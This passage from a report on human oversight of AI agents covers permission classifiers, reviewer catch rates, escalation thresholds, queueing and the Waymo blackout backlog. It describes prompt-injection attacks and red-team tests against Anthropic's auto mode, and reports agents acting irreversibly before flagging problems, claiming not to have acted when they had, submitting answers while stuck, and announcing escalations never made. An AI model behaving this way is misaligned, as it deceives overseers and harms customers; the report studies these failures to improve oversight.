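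Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals can damage the agent. If a developer trains a model on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the model will learn to produce more output like that. Its later outputs would be even harder to review well. They argue that this could happen but don't report a system in which it has.

The redesign adds friction, which may lead more people to switch off permission checks. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions already begin with the checks off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on them. An employer can forbid workers to switch off the checks, but it would still have to pay for the extra time workers spend on them. The proposals are also largely untested as a package, whereas auto mode has at least beaten ordinary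 reviewers in a controlled study.

The strongest objection is that Anthropic compared its classifier with an especially bad form of human review, one that interrupted people dozens of times for decisions that were almost always trivial. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more when asked about the whole task. The missing experiment would compare auto mode with people who review a handful of well-chosen actions a day.

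This kind of classifier also can't do all of a reviewer's work. It checks whether an action is destructive or outside the user's wishes, so it would likely let through a polite refusal of a day-33 refund.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, accepts that people who must constantly approve actions start clicking without thinking, and that auto mode is better. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. His example is a software package with instructions to download certain files before testing, when the download itself steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could reliably prevent this, and prefers to keep agents away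 from data and tools that an attacker could use to do harm.

Anthropic commissioned outside tests. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result mainly shows that the models themselves resisted the attacks. A test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is more informative about the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve auto mode. This cut the share of attacks the classifier missed from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to a set that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic says Apollo's attacks were unusually malicious, so the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use.

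In practice the two sides overlap more than their proposals suggest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed some of Anthropic's customers, who had set similar limits. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send emails or chat messages on his behalf. These are satisfied customers whom Anthropic selected, but their reasons are sensible, since a deleted server or a sent email is hard to undo.

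Gusto also reported that the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May, and took this as a sign that the classifier was useful. Without knowing how many of the blocks were justified, we can't tell whether the figure reflects useful blocks or needless ones. A needless block on a command usually does little harm, because Claude looks for another way or asks, but one at a returns desk might leave a customer waiting for days.

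Current evidence favours automated checks for frequent, technical decisions that a program can test, and people for rarer decisions that depend on facts or values the program doesn't have. It doesn't show whether people who see only the rare cases will still be good at handling them.

### Losing the skill to disagree

If a worker's catch rate falls from 60% to 30% over two years, the final error rate for the desk in the table rises from 3.9% to 5.4%. Her job would look the same, and she might feel more confident than when she started. Even employers who care only about the number of errors therefore have a reason to worry about skill loss.

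Bainbridge drew her warning about fading skills from process plants and flight decks. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied on AI did less critical thinking, became less alert to abnormalities and accepted more wrong suggestions.

Much of this evidence is indirect. One of the cited experiments found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that refund workers forget how to read a delivery record. Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions in several steps while the person tries to keep up, and that agents are changing too fast for people to form good habits. This is plausible, but measuring how much skill reviewers lose, and how quickly,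 would require a study that follows them for months.

The workers in the child-welfare study had learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would also have noticed the wrong scores. An employer such as a retailer could investigate this by comparing workers who settled refunds by hand before the agent arrived with those who have only ever reviewed the agent's work. If the newer workers caught fewer errors after the same amount of experience, the retailer would have good reason to train them first on handling cases without the agent.

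Mitchell and colleagues, like Bainbridge, recommend regular practice without the machine. Asking a worker to record her decision before she sees the agent's would provide some of the same practice during ordinary review. This takes longer, so the desk might do it for one case in 20. Some skills, such as calculating a refund mentally, may not be worth preserving. The skills that matter are the ones a worker needs to spot the agent's mistakes, such as knowing that a carrier sometimes marks parcels as delivered before they arrive.

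### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An employer can't calculate a catch rate from its override log, because the log doesn't contain the errors that everyone missed. It can estimate the rate by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these test cases "canaries" and suggest that an employer treat a run of missed ones as a reason for a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's study was in effect such a test, with one planted command for each of 1,053 people.

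At the returns desk, a supervisor could copy old cases in which the agent wrongly refused a refund, change the names and dates, and mix them into the review queue. The system must keep these cases away from real customers and payments. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, including the dull and subtle ones, because workers who catch absurd refusals may still miss a wrong refusal over a late parcel. They should also be rare, because if one case in five is planted, workers will look harder than usual and the measured catch rate will be too high.

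The desk also needs to know the false-override rate, so the supervisor should plant correct refusals too, including some that look suspicious. Suppose the workers reverse 18 of 40 planted errors and 6 of 200 correct refusals, for a catch rate of 45% and a false-override rate of 3%. If an audit of a random sample has shown that the agent is wrong 5% of the time, review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.6%. The catch rate is above the 38% threshold in the earlier example, but the higher false-override rate has raised the threshold to 57%.

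That result doesn't justify abolishing review. With so few planted cases, the true catch rate could be from about 30% to 60%, the false-override rate from about 1% to 6%, and the final error rate from about 3% to 9%. Running the test for several months would narrow these ranges. The supervisor could also check which correct refusals the workers reversed. If most involved customers who claimed that a parcel had come late when it hadn't, showing the carrier's date more clearly might solve the problem.

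Each worker will see too few planted cases for the retailer to rank workers by their results. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge and still found their estimates generally too imprecise to assess individual judges. Mitchell and colleagues also object that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people tend to work towards whatever their employer measures. A worker who fears missing a planted error can override more often, which raises both the catch rate and the false-override rate. The retailer can reduce this risk by telling workers that it plants cases, reporting results only for the whole desk, and always publishing the two rates together.

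## Escalating a case

Suppose the kettle in the day-33 refusal cost $120. A worker at the refund desk may grant exceptions only up to $100, so she has to pass the case to the team leader even if she is sure the refusal is unfair. A proper escalation sends the case and the information about it to someone with the authority to decide it. If she only emails the facts to the team leader, the case stays in her own queue and nobody acts on it. If she sends the case without the facts, the team leader has to find them again. If she sends everything to a colleague with the same $100 limit, the colleague can't grant the exception either, and the customer is still waiting for a decision.

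Agents can also announce an escalation that never happens. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs, counts a live transfer or a ticket for a human specialist as escalation, but not a phone number or a link to general support. *MemComposer* (2026) similarly distinguishes transfers the agent makes with its transfer tool from those it only announces.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund test in which an agent decided that a supervisor had to review the case and asked the customer for the supervisor's email address. When the customer objected, the agent apologised and promised that its own supervisor would write within one business day. A retailer should therefore count a case as escalated only once a named person or queue has received it.

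### Who starts an escalation

An agent can escalate a case as soon as it meets a problem, but only if it recognises the problem. An automated check can catch problems the agent misses, though only those somebody thought to check for. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building approval gates into the software around the agent and using them to get clarification as well as permission.

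A check can also give the agent a chance to try another approach before interrupting a person. Cursor reports that the classifier in its auto-review mode blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and first sends an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. About 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. Cursor's figures don't show how many of the blocks were justified.

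A worker who is reading the conversation may notice something that neither the agent nor the check was set up to detect. Customers know facts that nobody else does, such as when the parcel really came, but they also have a financial reason to misstate them.

How a case reaches a worker can affect how well it ends. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an agent that handled standard enquiries while they kept answering harder ones themselves. Another 345 workers answered everything without the agent. Software passed a chat to the supervising worker when the agent couldn't solve the problem or the customer became frustrated, and workers could also take over on their own judgement.

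The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but ratings fell substantially for the enquiries it handled. Workers maintained service quality when they took over unsolved technical problems, but did less well with frustrated customers, sending them fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They kept up their effort better when they stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer's frustration had set in.

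Alibaba randomised the workers but not the escalations, so the frustrated customers may have been harder to please anyway. Only 17% of chats received a rating. Still, the results are a good reason to escalate before customers get angry, rather than use anger as the main trigger.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's output is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is, L the loss from an uncorrected error, and k the cost of the review and the delay. Without escalation, the expected loss is pL. With escalation, the reviewer still misses some errors, so the expected loss is p(1 − r)L, plus the cost k. Escalation is cheaper when

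p(1 − r)L + k < pL, which simplifies to p·r·L > k.

Dividing by rL gives the threshold k/(rL), and a case is worth escalating when p is above it. If a review costs $6, an unfair refusal costs $120 and the reviewer corrects 60% of errors, the threshold is 6/72, or 8.3%. If she corrects only 30%, it is 6/36, or 16.7%. Fewer cases are therefore worth escalating to a weaker reviewer, because each review prevents less loss on average.

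If a third of late-parcel refusals are unfair, as in the earlier example, the retailer should escalate them whichever reviewer it uses. An ordinary refusal with a 5% chance of being wrong is below both thresholds.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the escalation rule for a reviewer who corrects every error. With the same costs, an agent following this rule would escalate whenever it was less than 95% sure. The threshold depends heavily on how much a review costs relative to a mistake. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, assumes that a review costs about 64% as much as a mistake, so even a perfect reviewer would be worth consulting only about decisions that were more than about 64% likely to be wrong.

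The loss L must include what the customer loses. A retailer that counted only its own money might set L near zero, since an unfair refusal saves it the price of the kettle.

The rule also leaves out false overrides. If the reviewer who corrects 60% of errors also reverses 2% of correct refusals, and each reversal also costs $120, the threshold rises from 8.3% to 11.3%.

The rule works poorly for irreversible harm. In principle a large enough L covers it, but an organisation rarely has enough past disasters to estimate L, and a small error in p or L could change the decision. Waiting for a person keeps open the choice to act or not. Listing the irreversible actions that always need approval is safer than letting the agent calculate whether to ask.

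Some people are also entitled to a human decision, whatever it costs. Where Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to human intervention, the organisation can't refuse on the grounds that a review would probably confirm the result. The retailer's promise to send every bereaved customer to a worker should have the same effect, though it rests on company policy rather than law.

### Choosing which cases to pass on

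Machine-learning researchers study this choice under the names selective prediction and learning to defer. In selective prediction, a model gives each case a confidence score and declines to answer when the score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 refund decisions. It escalates the 200 decisions it is least sure about, and these contain 30 of the errors. It keeps the other 800, so its coverage is 80%. Those contain 20 errors, so its selective risk is 2.5%, half the original error rate. If its confidence scores were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 escalated cases would contain about 10 errors, and the error rate on the rest would still be about 5%.

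Learning to defer also takes into account who will receive the case. Suppose the agent misjudges 20% of photographs of damaged kettles and 10% of late-parcel cases. Based on confidence alone, it would pass on the photographs first. But if the worker misjudges just as many photographs, passing them on may gain nothing. She can settle almost every late-parcel case from the carrier's record, so passing those on would help more. A system that learns to defer uses past decisions by both the model and the person, so it can account for this difference. It will need new records if the person's skill or workload changes.

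An agent that works in several steps has to decide repeatedly whether to escalate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. After each step, the agent updates its estimated chance of success and hands the case over if it expects a better result than from continuing. The case goes to a stronger model, not a person. The method's success depends on calibration, meaning that when the agent gives itself an 80% chance, it succeeds about 80% of the time.

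### Does an agent know when it is unsure?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or cancel a hotel booking. Each model predicted the decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, so that they could measure how much accuracy it required before acting. Qwen3.5-9B escalated half the time when accuracy was about 55%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was 91%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious.

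Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high for one group of online comments.

Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Training made Qwen3.5-9B almost perfect, as long as the prompt contained the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made up an optimistic one, and its score fell to about 84%. A retailer would do better to measure the agent's error rate for each kind of case and include it in the prompt than to ask the agent how confident it is.

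In longer tasks, an agent must first discover that information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, made vague or contradicted several pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of these problems.

With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3%. It asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and solved 5.3% of the tasks. No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. In some failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

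These scores probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, and a real colleague might respond helpfully to a vague question. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its gains on database tasks carried over to programming and vice versa, so training can reduce the weakness.

An agent could do well on such a test and still ask too often elsewhere. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, which means that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right.

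The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should not have. They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at handling conflicting evidence, where they got 28% of pairs right. At the refund desk, for example, a customer and a carrier might give different delivery dates.

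Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. The test counts a plain refusal as correct, so a good score doesn't prove that an agent would involve a person.

Models newer than those tested may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably more restrained. For now, a retailer should use automated checks for the cases it can foresee and treat an agent's request for help as a useful extra warning.

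### Who interrupts whom in real work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines millions of interactions. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but they could see only separate actions by agents that customers had built through Anthropic's public API. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the material, so Claude classified it.

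Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

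That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed. In Anthropic's later study of 1,053 testers, people missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for its stops and for users' interruptions were as follows.

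| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
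| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, and some of these probably answered questions the agent should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also notes that the data come from one company's models over a few months, and that people can test software more easily than many other kinds of work.

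Anthropic uses these results to argue against laws that would require approval of every action, a position that serves its commercial interest as a seller of agents. But its data also support requiring approval only for irreversible actions. These appeared to make up just 0.8% of actions through the public interface, so the requirement would rarely interrupt anyone. The share could be much higher at a refund desk, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible.

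### What to hand over

The worker with the $120 refusal now has to write to the team leader. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a test refund agent that must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before it pays. If the handover records which of these steps are complete and links to the evidence, the team leader needn't repeat them. The format below is a proposal for the invented case.

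| Part of the handover | Good version | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | May we refund $120 on day 33, although the limit is 30 days? | Customer unhappy about refund |
| Checks completed | Identity confirmed; order and carrier records attached | Customer's name |
| Facts that matter | Due 5 September, delivered 12 September, refund requested 4 October | Parcel apparently late |
| Rule | 30 days from purchase; no clause about late parcels | Outside policy |
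| Reason for escalating | Above the worker's $100 limit for exceptions | None |
| Actions so far | Refusal sent and return label cancelled; no refund promised | None |
| Reply promised | By 5 p.m. tomorrow | As soon as possible |
| Worker's view | Grant it, because the delay was the carrier's | Please advise |
| Next step | Worker will issue a new label and inform the customer | None |

With the poor version, the team leader has to find the order, ask the customer when the parcel came, open the carrier's record and check the policy. The customer has to explain everything again. The team leader may also overlook the cancelled return label, in which case the customer will have to write in again.

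A poor handover can also raise the threshold for p. If repeated work raises the cost of review from $6 to $12, the threshold doubles from 8.3% to 16.7%, as it would if the reviewer corrected half as many errors. Missing facts may also make her less accurate, which would raise the threshold further.

### Missed, needless and repeated escalations

Recall and precision distinguish the main kinds of escalation error. Recall is the share of cases needing a person that reach one, and precision is the share of escalated cases that needed one. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall but may have very low precision. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a triage agent for a regulated business exceeded 90% on both. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, but it suggests that agents can escalate well when the task is narrow.

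A missed escalation is hard to see because the case never enters anyone's queue. To find missed escalations, the retailer has to check a random sample of the cases the agent settled alone. Needless escalations are easier to count. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes one in which a customer wanted a price difference paid as a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent correctly explained that it could no longer change the payment method, then transferred the customer to a person anyway.

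A badly chosen rule can cause the same problem. The test agent in *trajectory-judge* must escalate whenever a customer is not eligible for a refund. At the invented retailer, that rule would send every customer who simply forgot the deadline to a specialist, and the specialists' queues would soon grow.

Deciding whether to escalate is harder when a customer demands a person. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer wants compensation for a flight already taken. The agent identifies that policy forbids it, but transfers the customer when they demand a supervisor. *XYEval* treats this as giving in to pressure. The transfer wastes everyone's time if the supervisor can't pay either, and if supervisors sometimes do pay, customers who insist get more than those who politely accept the refusal.

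But the customer may know something the agent has missed, and an agent that blocks every route to a person has no way to check whether its refusal was wrong. The refund agent could ask once what the customer thinks it has overlooked, then pass the case on if the customer still wants a person. The worker could still confirm the refusal. This takes more staff time than refusing the transfer, but it lets customers challenge a mistake without rewarding them for shouting.

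Some cases go back and forth. Suppose the agent sends the day-33 refusal to a worker, who sends it to the team leader, who returns it because the carrier's record is missing. If each of the three transfers costs $6, the $18 escalation is worthwhile only if the refusal had at least a 25% chance of being wrong. The escalation is even less worthwhile if the worker then puts the case back in the agent's queue and the agent refuses it again under the same rule.

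The retailer can prevent most of this by keeping one named person responsible for the case until somebody else accepts it. A specialist who returns a case should ask for a specific missing fact. The agent shouldn't be able to reopen a person's decision. After a second return, the case should go to someone who can settle all of it. If no such person exists, the retailer needs to change its table of decision rights.

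## When specialists become the bottleneck

A well-written escalation still has to wait if everyone who can settle it is busy. Suppose the retailer has three specialists for difficult refunds, each of whom settles ten cases an hour, and 24 cases arrive in an average hour. The specialists could settle 30, but cases still wait because they don't arrive at even intervals. Six may come within five minutes and none in the next twenty, and the specialists can't work ahead during the quiet spell. The average case waits about 6.5 minutes.

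### Why waiting grows faster than load

Utilisation is the rate at which cases arrive divided by the rate at which the available specialists can settle them. At this desk it is 24/30, or 80%. As utilisation approaches 100%, the specialists have fewer quiet spells in which to catch up after busy ones.

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance that a case has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
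| 15 | 50% | 24% | 1 minute |
| 24 | 80% | 65% | 6.5 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 82% | 16 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 91% | 36 minutes |
| 40 | 133% | Close to 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 24 to 28.5 cases an hour adds 19% to the work but makes the average wait more than five times as long.

The figures come from Erlang C, a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ the number that each specialist settles per hour. Then a = λ/μ is the average number of specialists the work keeps busy, and with three specialists the utilisation ρ is a/3. The chance P that a new case has to wait is

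P = B / (1 + a + a²/2 + B), where B = a³ / (6(1 − ρ))

and the average wait is P / (3μ − λ). For 24 cases an hour, a is 2.4, B is 11.52 and P is 11.52/17.8, or 0.647. The spare capacity is 6 cases an hour, so the average wait is 0.647/6 hours, or 6.5 minutes. At 28.5 cases an hour, P rises only to 0.907, but the spare capacity falls to 1.5. Most of the extra waiting comes from that smaller divisor.

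At 40 cases an hour, the backlog grows by ten cases every hour, so there is no stable average wait. After two hours, 20 cases are waiting. If arrivals then return to 24 an hour, the specialists can reduce the backlog by only six cases an hour, and clearing it takes another three hours and 20 minutes. Customers who write in during that time also wait longer because of the surge.

A small increase in the time each case takes can lengthen waits as much as extra cases can. Suppose handovers leave out facts the specialists need, so every case takes seven minutes instead of six. With 24 arrivals an hour, the average wait rises by about 25 minutes, from 6.5 to about 31.

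The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that settling times vary widely around their average, and that any specialist can take any case in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that specialists don't tire or rush. The averages apply to a queue that has been running for a long time. At 28.5 cases an hour, the queue would take days of continuous work to reach the 36-minute average, so a desk that starts each morning with an empty queue would do better than the table's averages.

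The assumption most likely to fail is that cases arrive independently. When a carrier delays a lorryload of 40 parcels, the agent may refuse 40 customers on the same morning for the same reason. If those cases reach the specialists together, on top of the usual 24 an hour, clearing them takes all the spare capacity for nearly seven hours. The retailer could not predict this from a month of ordinary days. However, because the cases share a cause, a single decision may settle all of them.

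### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars stood still at junctions on already congested streets.

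Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Some signals were dark by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and assistants took longer to answer. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to its depots.

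Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo says that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars, since one car can stop several times.

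According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the state commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The SFCTA lists at least three such cars. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers also had to queue to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

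These cars were all reacting to the same power cut, whereas a telephone exchange can usually treat its callers as independent. Waiting may also have created more work. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could depend on first moving another. He speculated that poor sorting, queuing and reassigning of requests might have caused longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone would explain. Waymo's filing contains no request volumes or response times, so outsiders can't check this.

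The staffing figures Waymo published on 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, don't settle what caused the December backlog either. Assistants answer requests as they come and don't watch particular cars, so 70 may be plenty when few cars need help at once. If the same number had been on duty in December and each request had taken 30 seconds, they could have answered 8,400 requests an hour, more than the roughly 7,000 dark signals the company reported for the whole day. If Waymo's staffing was anything like that, something else must have contributed to the backlog. Requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, few of the assistants may have been free or certified to answer them, or the software may have distributed them badly. At the city hearing two weeks later, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or to say when the company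 would have more capacity.

Waymo calls the outage a "unique challenge". Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator, disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). "This is not an edge case," she said. "California loses power all the time." In this report's terms, a dark signal was a foreseeable exception, and Waymo had foreseen it. The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and says they had worked in smaller outages. It apparently hadn't planned for hundreds of cars needing confirmation on the same evening. Each request took little work on its own, but every new one lengthened the wait for the cars behind it.

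Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for help. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the product manager Chinmay Jain said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. Waymo also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a system for ranking operational problems by priority.

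Marking the region is probably the most valuable of these, because it prevents the requests instead of helping people answer them faster. However, it also means that nobody confirms the car's decision at each junction. The company says its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly on the day, but it hasn't published a test of how they behave without requesting confirmation.

### Can more review let more mistakes through?

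Long queues also affect the people working through them. In the study of coding-agent users described earlier, the more prompts testers had already answered, the fewer dangerous commands they rejected. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how such a decline would affect how many cases an agent should escalate.

Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately included many hard ones. Turan labeled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should not happen at all. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system escalated every action whose score reached a chosen threshold and let the others run.

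The simulation used a formula to represent the reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached its capacity. After that, its chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, it would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

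| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions ran without review when the system escalated too little, and the exhausted reviewer approved them when it escalated too much. The best setting was in between for all three capacities.

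This was a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. If the curve fell more slowly, or recovered after a break, escalating everything could be best. The simulated reviewer is also unrealistically good at the start, since the real testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. And two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, which would be extremely unusual in everyday work. The 42% and 57% are therefore not estimates for any actual workplace.

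The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labeled 87 of the actions safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious role.

Still, the simulation shows an effect that is easy to overlook when setting the escalation threshold. A needless escalation takes some of a specialist's time and may also use up attention she needs for a more serious case an hour later. The size of this effect has yet to be measured in real specialists.

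### Sharing cases among specialists

Turan's simulation has only one reviewer. With several specialists, somebody also has to decide who takes which case. If each case goes to the person most likely to get it right, a specialist who is best at everything gets the entire queue.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, proposed DeCCaF, a method for dividing cases between an automated system and human experts. One model estimates how likely the system is to decide a case correctly. Another, trained on past decisions, estimates the same for each expert. A program then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, aiming for the lowest total cost of errors without giving anyone more cases than their limit allows.

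Suppose one refund specialist correctly decides 95% of both damaged-kettle and late-parcel cases. Her colleague correctly decides 93% of late-parcel cases but only 70% of damaged-kettle cases. If there is one case of each kind and each specialist has time for one, the first specialist should take the kettle, because her advantage is 25 percentage points there and only 2 on the parcel. That gives an expected 1.88 correct decisions, against 1.65 the other way round.

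Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. It needs only one expert's decision for each past case, which suits real organisations because few have nine people decide the same case. The automated model also learns from every kind of case, including those that usually go to people, so the system can keep working if some experts are away. But DeCCaF works on batches, so it suits an evening review of refusals better than an immediate decision about a car waiting at a junction. It also assumes that an analyst is as accurate on her first case as on her hundredth.

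*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that accounts for fatigue when deciding whether a person or an AI system takes each case. The paper cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. FALCON assigns each case based on the case itself and the number the person has already handled. An organisation can set limits on the share of cases that go to people, and the software learns by trial and error in simulated sessions how best to use that share. It may send a hard case to the person early in a session but leave an equally hard one to the AI system later, because the tired person would now do worse.

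Zhang and colleagues tested this on four collections of images, in sessions of 100 or 200 cases. The simulated experts first improved as they warmed up and then declined. On one collection, their accuracy peaked between 80% and 100% and then fell towards 40% to 50%, while the AI system was right about 65% of the time. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods, whatever share of the cases went to the experts. But the test favoured FALCON, because the researchers simulated the kind of fatigue that it takes into account and the other methods ignore. As in Turan's simulation, which borrows the idea, no real reviewers took part and the simulated experts never recovered during a session.

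A retailer could apply the main ideas without using either method. It could reserve its best specialist for the cases where she makes the most difference, cap the number of cases per shift, and avoid leaving the hardest ones until the end of the day. To find out whether fatigue affects its own reviews, it could plant errors and compare the catch rates early and late in a shift.

### Does mandatory senior sign-off help?

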